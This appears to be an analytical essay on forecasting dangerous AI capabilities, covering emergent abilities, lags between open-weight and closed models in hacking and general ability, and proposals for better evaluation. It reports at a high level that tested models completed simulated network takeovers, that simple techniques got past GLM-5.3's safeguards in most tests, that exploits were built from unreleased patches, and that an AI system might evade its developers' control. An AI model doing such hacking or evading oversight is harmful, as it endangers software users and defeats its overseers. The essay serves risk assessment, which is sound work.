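Researchers have long disputed whether dangerous abilities can appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps in ability were artefacts of how researchers scored the answers.

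This could happen with a sum whose ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Someone who saw only the scores for whole answers might think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic, even though its accuracy on each digit had improved steadily.

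Schaeffer's argument explains some jumps, but those jumps can still be dangerous because many attacks also succeed only if every step does. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps will complete the whole attack 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed 52% of the time. Counting completed steps can therefore give earlier warning than counting completed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 never took over AISI's simulated company network, but it completed half of the steps on average, which was a fairly clear warning before Mythos Preview succeeded.

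Forecasts of specific dangerous abilities have been poor so far, with errors in both directions. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded AISI's trend for hacking, even after AISI had revised it upwards. In biology, forecasters expected about five times as many beginners with AI to complete the laboratory tasks as actually did. Correct forecasts attract less attention, so these two cases may make the record look worse than it is, but they concern two of the dangers people worry about most.

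Trends in general ability are also less steady than they look. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend by nine months would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, but the new rate gives 0.12. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. The change does fit other evidence. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

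Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't show which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.7, but he says that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

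### How long before everyone has it

The best closed models are a warning sign for open-weight ones. Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, a model that anyone can download will probably have it before long. The table shows several estimates of the delay.

| What testers compared | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
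| General ability, average since January 2026 | The most capable at the time | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Other leading open-weight models had been 71 to 175 days behind at release.

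It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and frontier models is narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, but Epoch's later estimate for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months.

Extrapolating such trends has already produced a wrong forecast. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one general index and projected that the gap between open-source and frontier models would close on that date. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average gap on 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

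Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides the figures for another forecast of this kind. It estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the way Dborin's line turned out is a reason not to rely on this forecast.

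Hacking is an example of how defenders can use the time before a dangerous ability spreads. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

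Finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It built working attacks for about $1,000 per version. Five months may be long enough to find thousands of flaws but too short to get all the fixes onto people's computers.

These lags are also measured from the day a closed model was released, or at least announced. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the most recent was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. A test at release comes too late for dangers that arise inside a company, such as an AI system evading its developers' control.

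### What better tracking would measure

For each danger, evaluators could record how many steps a model completes, how much each success costs, and how both change with a larger budget. These results would still show progress after a simple pass mark stopped doing so. Morris and colleagues want evaluators to identify which spikes are growing fastest, so that society can strengthen power grids, banks and other vulnerable systems in time. Laboratory trials should also be faster or more frequent, so that their results aren't out of date when they appear.

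Written forecasts would also help if forecasters named the ability and its expected date before testing began. Evaluators could then learn which warning signs are reliable, instead of explaining each surprise afterwards.

Companies would also need to report on models they haven't released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three things: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is directly relevant to the warning time, because AI that speeds up research would shorten the doubling time that every threshold depends on.

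Outsiders need some way to check such reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to the company examined how much AI was speeding up its research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative because it could have helped competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.
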